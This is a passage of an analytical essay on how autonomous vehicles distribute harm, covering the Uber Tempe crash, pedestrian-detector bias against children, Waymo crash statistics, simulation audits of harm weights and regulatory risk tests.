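The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB did not find that Uber valued pedestrians less than occupants.

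A low harm weight cannot explain the software's behaviour during most of the approach. As long as the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path, the expected harm to her was close to zero, so a larger weight would have made almost no difference.

The one-second delay is more like a weight, because it has the same effect as raising the braking threshold to 100 percent for a second. Uber accepted a greater risk of missing a real hazard in return for fewer false alarms. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking, because in 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit an Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not give the causes, so it is unclear whether needless braking contributed to any of them.

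The rule against hard braking in unavoidable crashes is harder to defend. Hard braking makes such a crash less severe, so ruling it out usually makes sense only if the harm it would prevent is given a weight near zero. However, the rule was not specific to pedestrians, and could equally have let the car hit a truck at higher speed, with more harm to its own occupants. Uber also relied on the operator as the main safeguard, so an engineer who valued everyone equally could have approved the design after greatly overestimating how well a person would keep watching the road. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but criticised combining it with a rule that prevented the car from braking hard to make a crash less severe.

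After the crash, Uber removed both the delay and the rule, and let braking force build up four times as fast. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking with these settings 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph (35 km/h). On Monfort and Mueller's curve, that lowers the risk of death from about 35 percent to about 2 percent. With the old limit on how fast braking force could build up, the impact speed would still have been 30 mph or more.

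Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A detector usually gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the software discards any below a chosen minimum. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. These are the results for YOLOv12-X, a recent general-purpose detector:

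| Minimum score | Share of pedestrians missed | Extra misses for people with straight legs close together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 4.6 points |
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 12.1 points |
| 0.50 | 27.5% | 14.8 points |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 15.7 points |

Raising the minimum confidence score increased misses for everyone, but most for people who were already harder to detect. If the score were an accurate probability and the car braked only when it was above 0.5, a missed person would count no more than a false alarm. But confidence scores often don't match real probabilities, and a car can respond to a weak detection by slowing down.

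At a minimum score of 0.25, the eight detectors' average miss rate was 3.0 percentage points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people facing the camera. Hidden hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by about 21 percentage points, which is worrying because a parked car can hide these joints when someone steps out from behind it.

The best evidence on age comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, who tested eight detectors on images from four driving datasets. They labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age and 16,070 by gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513. The table shows the average share that the detectors missed:

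| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, but the age gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. One likely reason is that children take up less of the image. The gender gap was significant only at night. The average skin-tone gap was not significant, and the detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* reported a skin-tone gap of 7.52 percent, apparently from an earlier version of the same study.

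More recent results are mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found no significant skin-tone or gender bias in YOLO11, a recent detector, but did not test it on driving images. Chen and Grant report that another detector, YOLOX, had a detection score of 94.8 percent for men by day and 59.3 percent for women at night. Their comparison combines the effects of gender and darkness, and they give few details of their method. Li and colleagues found a much smaller difference with YOLOX, which missed 9.7 percent of men by day and 14.5 percent of women at night.

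There is less evidence about disabled pedestrians. DREDF (2025), an American disability-rights group, argues that training data often leave out wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that major driving datasets do not label mobility aids. They filmed students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park, then trained seven detectors on the footage. The best detector scored 72 out of 100 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, but none scored above 14 for cane users. The detectors often labelled cane users as pedestrians without a mobility aid. A car would still brake for someone with that label, though it might overestimate how fast they can cross.

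None of these 2025 and 2026 studies reports how often detectors miss children, so it is unclear whether the age gap persists in current systems. The tests also used camera images alone, whereas many self-driving cars add lidar and radar and have repeated chances to detect the same person. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 44 percent of children would miss a child in ten images in a row about 0.03 percent of the time. Misses may not be independent, however, because darkness or a parked car can affect all ten images. In Tempe, the software tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without ever recognising her as one.

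### Why a missed person resembles a discounted one

An underestimated probability acts like a lower weight in a braking rule, just as it does when a planner chooses a path. If a car brakes at a probability of 0.1 percent or more, and its detector assigns a child half the probability it would assign an adult in the same place, the car brakes for the child only when the detector would assign an adult at least 0.2 percent.

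Miss rates give a similar estimate. In tests by Li and colleagues, the detectors found about 56 percent of children and 76 percent of adults in day and night images combined. A planner that relied on a single image would therefore, in effect, give harm to children only 0.74 times the weight it gives harm to adults. At night, the ratio falls to 0.59.

Giving children more weight in the planner would not fix this, because the planner cannot apply a weight to a child the detector has missed. A weight of 1.36 for children would restore the average, but only by giving extra protection to children the car had detected, which could put other people at greater risk. It would also conflict with the EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics.

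Better sensing can reduce the risk to children without increasing anyone else's. Developers can add sensors that work in the dark, train on more images of children and wheelchair users, and keep an object's movement history when its label changes. Uber made this last change after the Tempe crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car from hitting her.

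Some improvements still involve a trade-off. Chen and Grant narrowed the gap between men by day and women at night from 35 points to 18 by changing the training, but the overall detection score fell from 85.2 to 83.1 percent. Lowering the confidence threshold for everyone would also detect more children, but it would cause more needless braking.

A planner can also slow the car where the detector is likely to miss people, such as beside parked cars near a school at dusk. The harm weight determines how much the planner will delay the occupants to protect someone the detector may have missed.

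## Measuring how a deployed fleet distributes harm

Crash records show who gets hurt in robotaxi crashes, even though the companies don't publish their cost functions or braking thresholds. A fleet driven by a neural network may not even have an explicit weight for harm to publish. The largest set of records comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

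### Who gets hurt in Waymo's crashes

Waymo's online safety hub compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injuries, it also adds the roughly 32 percent of crashes that people never report. Waymo counts any crash in which something touched its car, regardless of who caused it.

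| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, anyone | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Airbag fired only in another vehicle | 126 | 65 | 48% | 34–60% |

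The intervals assume that the human benchmark is exact and that each Waymo count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. Waymo (2026) announced the reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on 24 September. These reductions don't depend much on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark for pedestrians would be about 63 crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's 7 crashes would still be 89 percent fewer.

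Nobody can calculate separate injury rates for Waymo's passengers and for people in other cars, because the federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash. Airbags are the closest substitute, and they fire whether or not the car is carrying anyone. Waymo publishes one rate for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired and another for its own cars. Subtracting the second from the first gives the last row of the table. (Both airbag rows leave out Atlanta, where Waymo has no separate rate for its own cars.)

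Waymo's fleet cut crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars by 95 percent, but those that set off only another vehicle's airbag by about half. This gap is more likely to come from human drivers running into the back of Waymos, which tends to set off airbags only in the striking car, than from software that puts its passengers first. Injuries fell by 48 percent in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 96 percent in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

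Some rear-end crashes do follow from a decision by the software. Six of the 48 happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported another in August, in which police cited the human driver for following too closely. Running into a slowing car can be fatal for a motorcyclist. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died.

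Waymo's method also misses some harm to outsiders. In October 2025 one of its cars stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash doesn't count in the hub's comparison.

The independent evidence is less detailed. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate records and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68 percent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had. There were 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The overall reduction was only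 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

IIHS did not announce separate results for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The main evidence for these groups is a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Over 56.7 million miles, it found significantly lower crash rates than the human benchmarks for all three groups and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat the analysis, but no one can do the same for its competitors, which don't have to report their mileage. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes.

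### Why lower injury rates don't reveal the weight

A fleet can protect everyone better than human drivers do and still favour its own passengers. Suppose human drivers injure 100 occupants and 100 third parties over some distance. Two robotaxi fleets have the same excellent sensors, but different harm weights:

| | Occupants injured | Third parties injured |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 |
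| Fleet A | 10 | 10 |
| Fleet B | 8 | 15 |

Fleet B injures five more third parties than fleet A to spare two occupants, which makes sense only if a third party's injury is given less than 0.4 times the weight of an occupant's. Yet fleet B's record shows injuries down by 92 percent inside the car and 85 percent outside, mostly because of the sensors. An observer could detect the low weight only by knowing that fleet A's results were possible with the same equipment, and crash databases don't record what the cars could have done instead.

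Unequal reductions in harm don't show that the planner gives some people less weight, either. A planner that counted everyone equally would still have a worse record for people in other vehicles if those people kept driving into its car.

### How little zero deaths would prove

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died on American roads, and Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the rate for human drivers is about 2.1 pedestrian deaths per billion miles. At that rate, we would expect 0.58 deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have a 56 percent chance (e^−0.58) of killing no pedestrians over that distance.

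The general rule follows from the same formula. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing no deaths is the 95 percent upper bound:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

For Waymo's mileage, the bound is 11 deaths per billion miles, so even a record with no deaths would be compatible with a rate five times that of human drivers. Showing that the rate was no higher than the human one would take 1.4 billion miles without a death. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need another five and a half years to reach that total.

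The national average is an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, where few people walk. If the rate on Waymo's streets were three times as high, human drivers would have killed 1.7 pedestrians over the same distance. The chance that an equally dangerous fleet would kill no pedestrians would fall to 17 percent, which is still too high to rule out that Waymo's fleet is as dangerous to them as human drivers are.

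A single death would be equally weak evidence that the fleet's death rate is above the national rate, because the 95 percent interval would run from 0.04 to nearly 10 times the national rate. The death might also have nothing to do with the car's driving. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Under Waymo's counting rules, that is a fatal crash involving one of its vehicles.

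Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the whole question was still open. That is right about deaths but hard to defend for injuries, where the differences are far larger than chance could explain.

### What one collision can show

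Investigators can reconstruct a single crash in much more detail than any database provides. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, but its front right corner hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

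The report doesn't give the impact speed. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Waymo's figure of under 6 mph (10 km/h). Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h), according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026).

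That comparison seems to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253. Any car that approached at less than √253, or 15.9 mph, and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her.

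Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds about 1.8 seconds per 100 metres. The car was empty, so no passenger would have lost that time or faced any danger from braking. The collision therefore bears on how much delay Waymo accepts to protect a child its sensors can't yet see, not on how it weighs a pedestrian against an occupant. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into that tradeoff, including whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time and place.

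Cars can also endanger people without hitting them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos in November 2026 over school bus violations. Austin's school district had earlier counted at least 19 times that Waymos passed its buses. Such a pass doesn't add to the injury figures if no child is crossing.

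### Finding the weight with paired simulations

An auditor who could run the fleet's software in a simulator could measure the weight more directly by repeating one scene many times and changing the danger to one person at a time. For example, the car could pass between a cyclist and a concrete barrier. Moving the barrier closer raises only the occupant's risk, while moving the cyclist further into the lane raises mainly the cyclist's. An oncoming car would be less suitable than a barrier because it would put another third party at risk. For each position of the cyclist, the auditor moves the barrier closer until the car stops giving the cyclist extra room.

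At that switching point, the two paths are equally good to the software. One switching point would give the break-even weight if nothing but harm mattered. But swinging out also has a cost *c* in comfort and time, so the condition is

(extra harm to the occupant) + *c* = *w* × (harm spared to the cyclist).

Two switching points determine both unknowns. Suppose the car switches at an extra occupant harm of 0.0010 when swinging out reduces the cyclist's harm by 0.0020, and at 0.0026 when it reduces the cyclist's harm by 0.0040. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.0016 = 0.0020*w*, so *w* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.0006. An auditor who ignored comfort would have calculated *w* as 0.5 from the first point and 0.65 from the second.

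A learned policy may not switch sharply from one path to the other. The auditor would then run each version of the scene several hundred times and look for the point where the car chooses each path half the time. With 400 runs, the margin of error on that 50% estimate is about 5 percentage points. If different scenes give very different weights, the policy has no single weight. A flat collision penalty would produce this result.

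The result also depends on both how the software weighs harm and how accurately it perceives people. If the planner is a separate module, the auditor can run the test once with simulated sensor data and once with everyone's true position. A weight of 0.6 in the first test and 0.8 in the second would mean that perception errors reduce the cyclist's protection by a quarter. If a single network controls everything from camera to steering, the auditor can run only the first test, which is still the more important one for the cyclist.

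All this requires the current driving software, a simulator realistic enough that the software drives as it would on the road, and permission for thousands of runs. It also has to be repeated after major updates. The auditor should keep the scenes secret so that the developer can't train on them. Without the company's help, researchers could try a cruder version on a test track with a car anyone can buy, a dummy cyclist and foam barriers.

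There seems to be no published audit of this kind for a commercial fleet. Geisslinger and Tolksdorf and their colleagues did the reverse, setting the weights in their own planners and observing the resulting paths. Waymo has run its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo therefore already has most of the tools for such an audit, but its study did not measure whom the car protects when it has to choose.

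### Positive risk balance

Regulators mostly ask the simpler question of whether automated cars do less harm overall than human drivers. The German ethics commission called this reduction in harm a *positive balance of risks* and made it a condition for approving automated vehicles. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk makes a similar comparison.

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, among others, object that this permits risk transfer. Waymo's fleet, for example, could have had twice as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers would have had over the same mileage and still passed the test. At the human rate, its mileage would have produced about 1,024 injury crashes, including 93 with pedestrians. It had 183, including 7 with pedestrians. If it had instead had 186 with pedestrians, its total would have been 362, still 65 percent below the human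 figure.

Under the overall test, people who can't afford robotaxis or who walk everywhere would bear the added risk and get little of the benefit, even if the test saves the most people, as its defenders can argue.

### Testing each group separately

The alternative is to require that no group of road users fares worse than it does with human drivers, as the EU's expert group recommended in 2020. Based on its injury figures, Waymo would pass this test for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The test prevents the kind of transfer that Koopman and Widen object to, but it doesn't set a minimum harm weight. Fleet B in the example above would also pass, because both groups are much safer than they were with human drivers.

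The main drawback of measuring each group separately is that it takes longer, because each group has fewer crashes than the total. If human drivers would be expected to have *E* crashes over some distance, chance alone shifts the count by about √*E*. A fleet whose true rate is lower by a fraction δ would have about δ*E* fewer crashes. That difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96√*E*, when *E* is about (1.96/δ)². At that distance, the fleet has roughly an even chance of passing the test.

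| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the fleet is 50% safer | Miles needed if it is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 3.77 | 4 million | 25 million |
| Pedestrian injury | 0.34 | 45 million | 280 million |
| Cyclist injury | 0.24 | 64 million | 400 million |
| Motorcycle injury | 0.16 | 97 million | 610 million |
| Pedestrian death | 0.0021 | 7.2 billion | 45 billion |

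A fleet that drove 17 million miles a month and was 20 percent safer for everyone would need about six weeks to pass the overall test and three years to pass the test for motorcyclists. If the regulator kept the fleet at that size for those three years instead of letting it double, there would be about 450 more injury crashes, assuming the extra trips would have replaced human driving. Requiring proof based on deaths would delay expansion for centuries.

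A regulator could avoid most of this delay by letting a fleet grow until there is good evidence that some group is worse off. Large transfers of harm would show up quickly. A doubling of pedestrian injury crashes would become clear after about 11 million miles, less than a month of Waymo's driving, and a doubling for motorcyclists after 24 million. But a small transfer, such as a 10 percent rise for pedestrians, would take over a billion miles to detect.

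The result also depends on how the regulator defines the groups. Pedestrians as a whole could become safer while children became less safe, and detectors miss children more often than adults. Waymo's hub has no separate category for children. If children made up a tenth of injured pedestrians, confirming that a fleet was 20 percent safer for them would take 2.8 billion miles of driving, ten times as many as for pedestrians in general.
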